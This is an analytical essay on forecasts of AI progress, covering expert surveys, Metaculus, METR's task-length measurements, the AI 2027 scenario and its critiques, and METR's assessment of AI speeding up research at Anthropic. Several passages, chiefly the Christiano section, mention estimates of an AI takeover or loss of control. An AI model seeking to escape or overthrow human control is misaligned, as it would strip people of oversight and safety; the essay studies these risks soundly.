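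Tournament participants sometimes gave inconsistent forecasts. The survey after the tournament asked for the probability of "transformative AI" by 2070, which it defined as world output in some year exceeding any earlier year's by more than 15%. It also asked for the probability of such growth by 2100, without using that label. The AI experts' median was 15% for 2070 and 5% for 2100, although the probability by 2100 cannot be lower than the probability by 2070. The superforecasters' medians, 3.8% and 3%, were also in the wrong order. The label probably led people to think about AI instead of growth.

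### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In 2025 the institute began asking a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), questions about AI every month. The panel consists of more than 300 experts from computer science, industry, economics and policy, 60 superforecasters, and about 1,400 members of the public for comparison.

The institute had to correct its first report on the panel. It had written that the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks. In November 2025 readers pointed out that panellists had instead predicted what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that the rapid scenario was closer to reality than a slow or a moderate one.

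A predicted share of votes is not a probability. Two experts could both answer 23% if one was certain that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario, which means it would not win a majority, and the other saw a 23% chance that the whole panel would choose it and a 77% chance that nobody would. The closest of the three scenarios may also match events poorly, so even a unanimous vote would not show that every part of the description had come true. The institute changed the wording to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. One forecaster who had answered the question admitted misdescribing it in the same way, which suggests that some of the other answers may rest on a misreading.

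The AGI question in the panel's eighth wave (20 April to 11 May 2026) avoids the confusion by asking for the probability of a majority verdict. The median expert gave an 80% chance that more than half the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming the panel does agree by then, the Forecasting Research Institute reports a median date of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

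All these dates assume that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying the experts' probabilities by 80%, the chance that it does, gives roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so their overall forecast passes 50% only in the late 2050s. The threshold is also a little unclear, because the full definition requires AI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional, but a footnote describes it as outperforming the top human.

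In 2022, superforecasters' median date for advanced AI was 14 years later than the experts', but in 2026 their date for AGI was three years earlier than the experts'. The definitions and the panels differ, so the size of the change means little. But LEAP's definition looks harder to meet than the tournament's list of tests, so the new wording is unlikely to have made the superforecasters' date earlier.

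The same panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 in 2025 and again in 2026, using a ten-point scale devised by Nate Silver on which credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most individuals' ratings changed by less than a point.

Some short-range forecasts from the eighth wave were nearly overtaken while the survey was still open. Panellists predicted the longest software task that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey began, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

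### Forecasts of a threefold acceleration

In 2025 the institute worked with METR on a small pilot about whether automating AI research would speed up AI progress. Eight experts and ten superforecasters estimated the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by as large a factor as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. This would mean three years of progress in each year. If effective compute normally grew tenfold a year, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year.

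METR also asked the forecasters to suppose that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' median rose only from 20% to 20.5%, while the superforecasters' rose from 8% to 18%. Neither group thought it would be very informative if AI beat people on day-long research tasks, since many already expected that by 2027.

Experts and superforecasters disagreed again when METR asked about effects on society, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, or a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' medians were above 18% for all four events in the survey, and the superforecasters' were below 0.5%. The gap remained even when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. The experts generally thought such an acceleration implied AGI, and that AGI implied enormous change, while superforecasters expected physical obstacles and human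 intervention to prevent such change. The survey had only 18 participants, and some of their forecasts differed by several orders of magnitude, so the exact medians could easily have been different. These forecasts can be checked against METR's later investigation of progress inside Anthropic.

### Metaculus

Anyone can make forecasts on the website Metaculus and revise them at any time, so its medians respond to news faster than a survey does. Its estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe rose from 6% in summer 2022 to 15% about a year later, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, according to Astral Codex Ten. When the institute contacted some tournament participants again in May 2023, most kept their original forecasts. Metaculus is popular with people who already worry about AI, which may explain some of the difference.

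Metaculus has two long-running questions about AGI, one on "weakly general" AI and a more demanding one on the first general AI system. At the end of October 2022, the median forecasts were 2028 and 2040. In Metaculus's list of AGI questions in July 2026, they were August 2028 and October 2032.

The forecast for weakly general AI has therefore stayed in the same year while the wait shrank from about six years to two. Older forecasts, by contrast, always put human-level AI about 20 years away. It may soon be clear whether the forecasters were right about weakly general AI. The date for the first general system has moved eight years earlier, and one tournament team noted that it had already moved from about 2057 to 2042 earlier in 2022. Well-informed forecasters should be as likely to move a date later as earlier, because their forecasts should already include any change they could foresee.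 A series of revisions towards earlier dates is weak evidence that they have been reacting too slowly and that 2032 could still be too late.

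## AI 2027 and the extrapolation of task length

The software question that METR's May 2026 result nearly overtook was about a time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. Time horizons appeal to forecasters because they put very different models on one scale and have grown at a fairly steady rate for years. The AI Futures Project extrapolated that growth to forecast when AI could replace programmers. It published the forecast in April 2025 alongside *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario that ends in superintelligence. Its forecasters moved their dates later twice in 2025 and earlier three times in 2026. The dates are unstable because they depend heavily on how the curve continues beyond what METR has measured.

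### How METR measures a time horizon

METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, then has an AI model attempt the same tasks. METR then fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success at each task length. The model's 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which it has those chances of success.

METR's first study combined three sets of tasks because no single test was both easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains. One set has 66 small steps that take a software developer between 1 and 30 seconds. Another, RE-Bench, has research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

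The fitted curve has the form

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *b* is 1, halving the length of a task doubles the odds of success. A model with a 50% horizon of four hours then succeeds on 67% of two-hour tasks and 80% of one-hour tasks, but it reaches 99% only on tasks of about two and a half minutes. A four-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an employer could hand over four-hour jobs and forget about them. It also doesn't mean that the model works for four hours, since it may finish in minutes.

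| Model | Date | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The rows are not perfectly comparable. The GPT-2 figure comes from the first study, and the next four come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used a revised set of tasks. In March 2026 METR also corrected its method, which lowered recent models' figures by up to 20%.

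METR considers any measured horizon above 16 hours unreliable because too few of its current tasks are that long. Suppose a test has ten tasks of about 16 hours and nothing longer, and *b* is 1. A model that completes six of the ten has a fitted horizon of 24 hours. Completing seven raises it to 37 hours, and completing eight raises it to 64. So one lucky success can add a working day or more to the result.

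The estimated growth rate depends on the year the trend is measured from. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, the 50% horizon doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. In April 2025 Astral Codex Ten's *AI Futures* reported that OpenAI's newest models were on the faster curve the AI Futures Project had predicted, not on METR's original seven-month doubling trend. A trend measured from 2024 covers the period when companies began training models to carry out long tasks with tools, but it rests on fewer models and may include a one-time gain from that training.

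### From task length to a date

A person works about 2,000 hours in a year. Going from 16 hours to 2,000 is a factor of 125, or seven doublings. These would take about 20 months at 89 days per doubling and about 45 months at 196 days. The table adds a middle rate of four months per doubling and two lower starting points.

| Starting point for year-long tasks | 89 days | 4 months | 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
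| 16 hours, at 50% success | 20 months | 28 months | 45 months |
| 3.1 hours, at 80% success | 27 months | 37 months | 60 months |
| 1.6 hours, if real work is ten times harder | 30 months | 41 months | 66 months |

These give dates between late 2027 and autumn 2031, counting from March 2026, when METR evaluated Mythos Preview. All of these dates depend on growth staying exponential for seven to ten more doublings.

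It is also unclear what an AI with a year-long horizon could do in an ordinary job. METR's tasks are tidy, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR rated how "messy" its longer tasks were on a 16-point scale, and Second Thoughts reports an average of 3.2, with none above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. METR found fairly similar trends across the levels of messiness its tasks covered, but could not check higher levels. Second Thoughts adds that AI may improve at different rates in different kinds of work, as solar panels and wind turbines have become cheaper at different rates.

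Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* shows how much the type of task matters. It predicts that by the end of 2026, AIs will have a 50% horizon of years to decades on fairly difficult software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. Yet it gives full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 a probability of slightly under 30%, up from about 15%. A forecaster can therefore expect a horizon of years on selected tasks and still doubt whether AI can replace researchers.

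Sceptics of the trend have also made forecasts that missed. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors report and now works at METR, made predictions about AI for that year. The next month, she wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), that her software forecasts were already much too conservative.

### How AI 2027 turned the trend into a scenario

Kokotajlo and Alexander's *AI 2027* describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI agents take over more and more of its research. OpenBrain has a superhuman coder in March 2027. By mid-2027, its agents have automated most of its research, and progress is ten times as fast as it would ordinarily be. Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher, comes next, and superintelligence arrives by the end of the year. The scenario has two endings, and government policy largely decides whether humanity survives.

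In *AI 2027*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Scott Alexander said the scenario was meant to fill in the steps between the chatbots the public saw and the AGI that company leaders were promising within about three years. The writers also wanted to be right, although Alexander said the median outcome for such a forecast was total humiliation.

AI 2027 gave a detailed account of an early date that it treated as plausible, but many readers took it as a prediction that AGI would arrive in 2027. The forecasters did not consider that year the most likely. Eli Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030, later than the December 2028 that his model gave. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that worked on the same timelines forecast, predicted that superhuman coders would take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters expected.

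AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) defines a superhuman coder as an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at the leading AGI company does, while being much faster and cheaper. Its simpler method starts from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months, and extrapolates to the date when the horizon will be long enough for a superhuman coder. Lifland set the required horizon at 10 years, to allow for the difference between METR's tasks and real work, while another forecaster set it at only 1.5 months.

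The method gave about 40% probability to exponential growth and about 40% to a faster curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The first takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05, and so on. The total time for *n* doublings is

4.5 × (1 − 0.9^*n*) ÷ 0.1 = 45 × (1 − 0.9^*n*) months

so even infinitely many doublings take only 45 months.

| Horizon required | Constant doublings | Each doubling 10% shorter |
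|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months of work | 45 months | 29 months |
| 1 year | 58 months | 34 months |
| 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |
| Infinite | never | 45 months |

The two forecasters' requirements differ by a factor of 80, which moves the date by 28 months on the exponential curve but by only 8 months on the faster curve.

The assumption that AI was already speeding up AI research, and would do so increasingly, then brought both sets of dates forward. In the more elaborate method, which the forecasters preferred, removing this assumption moved Lifland's median about four years later.

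### titotal's criticism and the authors' reply

In 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal examined the model's code and published a long critique, criticizing mainly the faster curve. The 45-month limit does not depend on the starting horizon, so the curve would reach any required horizon within that time even if AI could do almost nothing today. A reader of the forecast had shown this by cutting the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The modified simulation still put the most likely date for a superhuman coder in mid-2026, though its median moved to 2035.

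The forecasters had argued that long tasks might get relatively easier, since someone who can manage a week's project may need few new skills for a year's. titotal thought they were more likely to get relatively harder. He argued that an amateur with tutorials can get through a week of programming, but a year-long project needs someone with years of experience, and AI has far fewer examples of such projects to learn from. He also objected that the model used exactly 10% in every run, although this was one of the numbers that most affected its results.

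He next tested the assumed research speed-up by projecting it back in time. The projection implied that AI progress was about 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, but one of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%.

The more elaborate method was meant to depend less on the curve. It estimated when AI would match the best human experts on RE-Bench, then added the time needed to close several remaining gaps. But titotal found that for RE-Bench, the simulation used dates the forecasters had entered themselves instead of their curve fit. Lifland replied that the fit had informed those dates.

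titotal also fitted two three-parameter curves to METR's 11 data points. They matched the past about equally well, but by 2030 one had reached an infinite horizon and the other a few months. The data could not choose between them.

Later measurements also have not settled whether the doubling time is constant or shrinking. About 13 months passed between the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had the 15-minute horizon, and METR's evaluation of Mythos Preview. Over that period, a constant doubling time would raise the horizon to 1.9 hours, and a shrinking one would raise it to 2.4 hours. METR measured 3.1 hours. Progress has been at least as fast as both curves predict before the research speed-up is included, which counts in the forecasters' favour, but the two predictions are still only half an hour apart.

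Lifland checked the critique for errors before publication, accepted some of its points and agreed that a widely shared graph did not represent the model. His May 2025 revision allowed the 10% figure to vary and moved his dates later. The authors still defended the general approach. One pointed out that they had nearly finished the scenario before METR published its trend, so the scenario did not rest on that trend alone. They later justified a curve that reaches infinity by arguing that some future AI should outperform people at tasks of every length. This is a reasonable expectation about the distant end of the curve, but it doesn't show that the curve bends upwards over the range that matters for a forecast of the next few years.

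### The revisions of 2025 and 2026

The forecasts are for different milestones, so the dates in the table are not a single series.

| Revision | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Lifland 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo late 2029, Lifland 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo mid-2028, Lifland mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo end of 2028, Lifland about 2030 |
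| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 for all the authors |

An AI is an Automated Coder (AC) if the leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This bar is slightly lower than the one for a superhuman coder. The bar for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) is higher. A company would rather rely on a SAR alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. Lifland's median stayed near 2030 between April and August, but by August it applied to the harder milestone, so his view had probably shifted earlier.

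The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) rebuilt the group's earlier model around three stages: the automation of coding, the automation of "research taste" (skill at choosing and interpreting experiments), and self-improvement. The new model put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one, mainly because the group now expected less of a speed-up from AI before that point. The group said that improving the model had changed its views more than new data had. Lifland gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by mid-2027 and a 10% chance of none before 2085. He also gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow an Automated Coder within a year, and a 60% chance that it would follow within three.

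Some news reports treated this as the group retreating from a prediction of AGI in 2027. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) replied in *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027* that they had never been confident of that date.

The new model's forecast still depended on the shape of the curve. When one reader set each doubling to be no easier than the last, the model did not produce an Automated Coder until 2042. In *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026), METR's Thomas Kwa used a model with fewer parts and reached a date close to Lifland's, although for a different milestone.

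In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians about a year and a half earlier. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

Lowering the requirement from three years to one saves about six months at a four-month doubling time. In April 2026, forecasters were using an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours. A year-long horizon is 10.4 doublings from there, which takes 57 months at the old rate and 42 at the new one. Even the faster rate gives a date of autumn 2029, over a year after Kokotajlo's median. His earlier date must come mostly from the assumptions that make growth faster than exponential.

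**August 2026.** Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, conceded two of the method's main weaknesses. Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, and people disagree strongly about how sharply the trend will bend. The group therefore gave the most weight to "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. If uplift minus 1 grows exponentially, the wait is

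doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that its excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would need an uplift of 20. On these estimates, the excess must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in spring 2028. The wait would be 13 months if uplift was already 4, as Anthropic staff reported, and 44 months if it was only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treated as roughly the lowest possible value.

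The new method removes the need to guess a horizon, but it depends on a current speed-up that nobody has measured well. Kokotajlo was somewhat reassured that estimates based on horizons, uplift and revenue gave him nearly the same date. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because he chose the parameters for all three, and the authors acknowledged that they might unconsciously have favoured values that fitted their existing views.

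In November 2026, METR's investigation of AI progress inside Anthropic prompted the largest change. Lifland and colleagues all now thought an SAR would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately and substantially slowed development. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI, their standard for AGI, would arrive before 2028. If METR was right, they said, the speedup in progress from AI was five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. They published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, but thought these very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

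thezvi agreed with the direction of the change but criticised its size. He argued that the companies had already described their internal pace, so a report confirming it should not have moved anyone so far. He would find it surprising, but not shocking, if nothing close to an SAR existed by the end of 2028.

### What the swings say about the method

A careful forecaster can still make large revisions. Suppose Lifland had given a 10% chance in December 2025 to an SAR by the end of 2027. If he was well calibrated, his 10% estimates should rise to 50% at most one time in five, since otherwise the events he gave a 10% chance would happen more than one time in ten. A jump of this size is therefore unusual but legitimate. His revisions also went in both directions, which is better than always moving the date earlier.

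The reasons for the revisions are more worrying than their size. The December change came mostly from rebuilding the model, and part of the April change came from one person's impression of a new product. In the comments on LessWrong's copy of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a co-author said that clear evidence of a faster-than-exponential METR trend would move them towards much shorter timelines, but the evidence that moved them most in November was an estimate of the speed of research at a single company. Kokotajlo's August model had implied that such a large speed-up was very unlikely, so the estimate is a reason to doubt the model or the measurement, as well as to move the date.

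The models are more useful for showing which assumptions a date depends on than for predicting the date itself. In these models, the bend in the curve affects the date more than the threshold does, and a different estimate of current uplift moves the date by more than two years. A median given to the nearest quarter suggests far more precision than the method has. Lifland's 80% range of mid-2027 to 2085 was probably a more honest summary of what he could infer from the model in December.

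### Naam's case from real research tasks

In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), Naam objects that the benchmark gives a misleading picture of what AI can do. He compares the published trends with data on tasks that staff at OpenAI and Google gave to AI. At 80% success, the horizon was about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after he raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools.

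Forecasters also estimate horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, using the rule that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points. The rule predicted roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six for Google, which Naam found to be 33 and 41 times the real horizons. The original *AI 2027* curve was more than 100 times too high. METR had expected some difference because an expert who knows a codebase can work up to ten times as fast as the generally skilled people it timed, but it had not expected a difference this large.

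Naam acknowledges that exponential growth could close a hundredfold gap in about seven doublings. His stronger claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either the scenario or METR's trend implied. If that continues, the benchmark curve would overstate the speed of progress as well as its current level.

However, four months is a short period, and OpenAI's staff choose which tasks to give to AI. If they give better models messier work, the success rate for tasks of a given length can stay flat while the models improve. If they avoid tasks they expect AI to fail, the success rate could instead make the models look better than they are. A stronger test would be to give successive models the same sample of real tasks.

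The AI Futures Project had answered part of Naam's criticism before he made it. Lifland set his ten-year requirement to allow for messy work, and in August the group stopped relying mainly on time horizons. The November forecast depends mainly on the pace of research, which AI can speed up even while its horizons are short.

But an SAR has to do more than help. Suppose it must complete year-long research projects with 80% reliability by the end of 2027. Reaching that from a horizon of 16 minutes in October 2026 would take about 13 doublings in 14 months, or one a month. Even month-long projects would require a doubling about every six weeks. The November forecast could still be right given Naam's data, but only if real-world horizons grow much faster than METR has found on its benchmark.

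### Paul Christiano's forecast

Paul Christiano reached a conclusion similar to the AI Futures Project's without publishing a comparable model. Christiano (2026) expects AI to improve much faster within a year or two as it starts to automate AI research. He made this forecast in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, three Hinton Lectures given in Toronto in November 2026.

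His main analogy is with mathematics. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports his view that AI produced more mathematical advances in October 2026 than were made in the previous decade. He asked what would happen if machine learning went the same way. He granted that machine learning is messier and depends more on computing power, but thought companies' much larger effort to automate it could make up for this. The analogy is suggestive, though proofs are often much easier to check than new training methods.

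Christiano's published estimates are for several different events:

- In an interview with Patel, he saw a "reasonable chance" that within a year companies would produce AI much better than people at almost everything. thezvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Patel's paraphrase, a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down.
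- In the lectures, he described the risk of an AI takeover as high within three years and "material" within 6 to 18 months.
- If developers built AI as fast as they could, he thought a takeover would be "something like a coin flip". He hoped for better, but considered the risk exceptionally high even with realistic policies.

Multiplying one in three by one half gives about 17%, but this would be his estimate of a takeover within a year only if he also gave a 50% chance of takeover when superintelligence arrives within a year. His 50% estimate has no date and covers slower routes to superintelligence as well as the fastest one.

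In September, Christiano had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 15% over three years, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde* (2026). His use of "high" in November suggests a larger number, but he gave none for the same event and period, so it is unclear how much his estimate changed. His alarm is more notable because he argued in 2018 that takeoff would be gradual enough for its effects to appear in the economy beforehand.

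Christiano and other alarmed forecasters formed their views only partly independently, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. They were reacting to much of the same news, including METR's investigation, and Mother Jones describes them as a small world in which Christiano and Cotra are married to each other. Cotra said that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, but she called for far more and better evidence than METR had been able to publish.

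## METR's 2026 investigation of AI progress inside Anthropic

The METR investigation that prompted the forecasters' November revisions ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR published its conclusions on 5 November in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, and that most of the acceleration probably came from the company's own use of AI. The assessment is perhaps the closest anyone has come to measuring the feedback that Good imagined, but outsiders cannot check most of the evidence.

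### Access and redactions

Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, spending on AI agents, staff surveys and forecasts for a future model. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees and worked closely with two Anthropic researchers it considered the company's best informed on measuring acceleration. Anthropic held back a small amount of information it considered too sensitive. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of this material and its statement that the full report was about 100 pages long.

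In return, Anthropic could redact any non-public information in the published version. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted information. The findings did depend on it, because Anthropic removed ["a majority of the evidence we found most informative"]. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal.

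These terms were still more informative than those of an earlier pilot that METR ran with several AI companies. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a company in that pilot could withdraw silently at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information, so readers cannot know whether a company with worrying results dropped out.

METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free access to their models. This funding makes it more independent than a paid consultant, but it still needs the companies' cooperation to do this kind of work.

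### From index scores to a growth rate

METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In outline, the calculation has four steps:

1. Score Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, on the index.
2. Estimate how many points a year the scores gained before October 2025.
3. Estimate how many points a year they have gained since then.
4. Divide the later rate by the earlier one.

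METR estimates that the later rate of improvement is 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Thomas, in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*, illustrates the method with an index whose yearly rise doubles from 15 points to 30. With the same earlier rate of 15 points, METR's central estimate would put the later rate at 28.5 points a year, with an interval of 22.5 to 42. The faster improvement does not make the models twice as capable, nor does it necessarily mean that Anthropic releases them twice as often.

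Unreleased models strongly affect this estimate. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October 2026. Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 times in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, the safety document published with the model. METR says its own figure is higher because it includes newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

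The newer models also help to distinguish a lasting change of pace from a single jump. Suppose an index normally rises by 15 points a year, but one unusually good model adds an extra 10. That year's gain of 25 points looks like a 1.7-times speed-up, but the next year's gain will be 15 again. If the pace has changed lastingly, the next year's gain will also be 25. thezvi says that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as showing a jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate, but that the internal models make this reading untenable. The internal models do count against it, but three models that finished training within about four months are a short record from which to infer a new trend.

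METR's overall judgement differs slightly from the index result. Most project staff thought that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. This wider range allows for doubts that the confidence interval does not cover. Thomas notes that the estimate varies by more than the interval when METR uses different methods.

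Epoch AI's public index shows no comparable acceleration, which raises another doubt. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, could not get a clear explanation of how the two indices differ. His best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and more tasks in which a model works independently, while progress in advanced mathematics has more influence on Epoch AI's. He would watch Anthropic's index more closely because those coding skills matter more for starting a feedback loop. That makes it useful as an early warning, but for the same reason, a doubling on it could overstate how much faster AI is improving in general.

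### Ruling out training compute

The simplest alternative explanation, that Anthropic bought more chips, would account for the faster rise in scores only if the growth in its training compute sped up. Compute was already growing before October 2025, and steady growth would produce a steady rise in scores.

Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling of training compute adds 5 points to a model's score, and compute doubles twice a year. Compute then supplies 10 of the 15 points gained each year, and better algorithms and data supply the other 5. For compute alone to raise the yearly gain to 28.5 points, it would have to supply 23.5, which takes 4.7 doublings a year. Training compute would then grow about 26-fold a year instead of fourfold, a change that would be hard to miss for anyone with the company's records.

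METR had those records, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Outsiders have reason to trust this conclusion more than most of the others, because a company can measure its training compute directly. The acceleration could still have come from Anthropic hiring more researchers, collecting better data, giving its staff more computing power for experiments, or having a run of good ideas.

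### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR estimates that AI is responsible for about 80% of the present acceleration, but stresses that this number is very uncertain. In its main conclusions, it says only that AI probably accounts for more than half of the acceleration. METR thinks that other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, and that AI's contribution has grown since.

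The 80% refers to the acceleration, not to all of Anthropic's progress. If the company is moving at 1.9 times its earlier pace, the acceleration is the extra 0.9. Eighty per cent of that is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate. This matches the factor the AI Futures Project inferred from the study. The next table repeats the calculation for other totals within METR's range.

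| Total speed-up | Speed-up from AI if its share is 50% | Speed-up from AI if its share is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.15 times | 1.24 times |
| 1.9 times | 1.45 times | 1.72 times |
| 2 times | 1.5 times | 1.8 times |
| 3 times | 2 times | 2.6 times |

METR could not measure AI's contribution directly, because there was no comparable company without Anthropic's models to show how fast Anthropic would have progressed without them. It had to make a judgement from its records and interviews. METR had thought a significant acceleration unlikely in advance, because research has diminishing returns and depends on growing compute. An acceleration would therefore probably have required a large increase in some other input, and the use of AI is an obvious candidate. But this argument depends on ruling out the alternatives, and readers cannot check how METR did so because so much of the evidence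 is missing.

There is some indirect reason to take the 80% seriously. thezvi reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. People who change their minds after seeing confidential evidence are more persuasive than people whose opinion it confirms. But METR's staff disagreed among themselves, and their understanding of possible bottlenecks changed several times as they received more information. An outsider could reasonably conclude that AI has noticeably sped up Anthropic's research without treating the 80% as a measurement.

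Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure staff had reported a few months earlier when using Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into their answers and because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same amount.

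Suppose AI makes a researcher 12 times as fast at tasks that used to take half the working week, and no faster at the rest. The week's work then takes 0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 12, or about 0.54, of a week, so the researcher is about 1.8 times as productive overall. Someone thinking mainly of the accelerated tasks might still answer "12". People may also count work that they would not have bothered to do without AI, which makes their output look larger without bringing the next model much closer.

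### Reasons the estimate could be wrong

AECI consists largely of tasks that a computer or a language model can grade. METR is less sure how far the acceleration extends to messier work. AI companies can train models directly on tasks with checkable answers, so scores on those tasks may rise faster than usefulness elsewhere. METR has also sometimes seen AECI grow more slowly than the models' practical effects.

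The estimated speed-up also depends on the baseline, because it is a ratio of two growth rates and a slow earlier period would inflate it. METR lists reasons to think that Anthropic's growth in the baseline period, 2023 to 2025, was unusually low. If the company would normally have progressed 20% faster than it did then, the speed-up falls from 1.9 times to about 1.6 times, and if it would have progressed 50% faster, to about 1.3 times.

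Progress across the industry does not seem to have been slow at that time. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well steady and accelerating curves predicted held-back data, and found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. It attributed this to reasoning models, which do more computation before answering and first appeared during METR's baseline period. This evidence weakens the objection somewhat, but Anthropic's progress could have been slower than its competitors'.

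Anthropic staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by helping people, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, summarises METR as concluding that AI cannot yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model. A doubled pace of research therefore does not mean that AI has taken over the work, or that the feedback loop would continue without people. Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027. His projection assumes that the remaining work is no harder to hand over than the work Claude already does.

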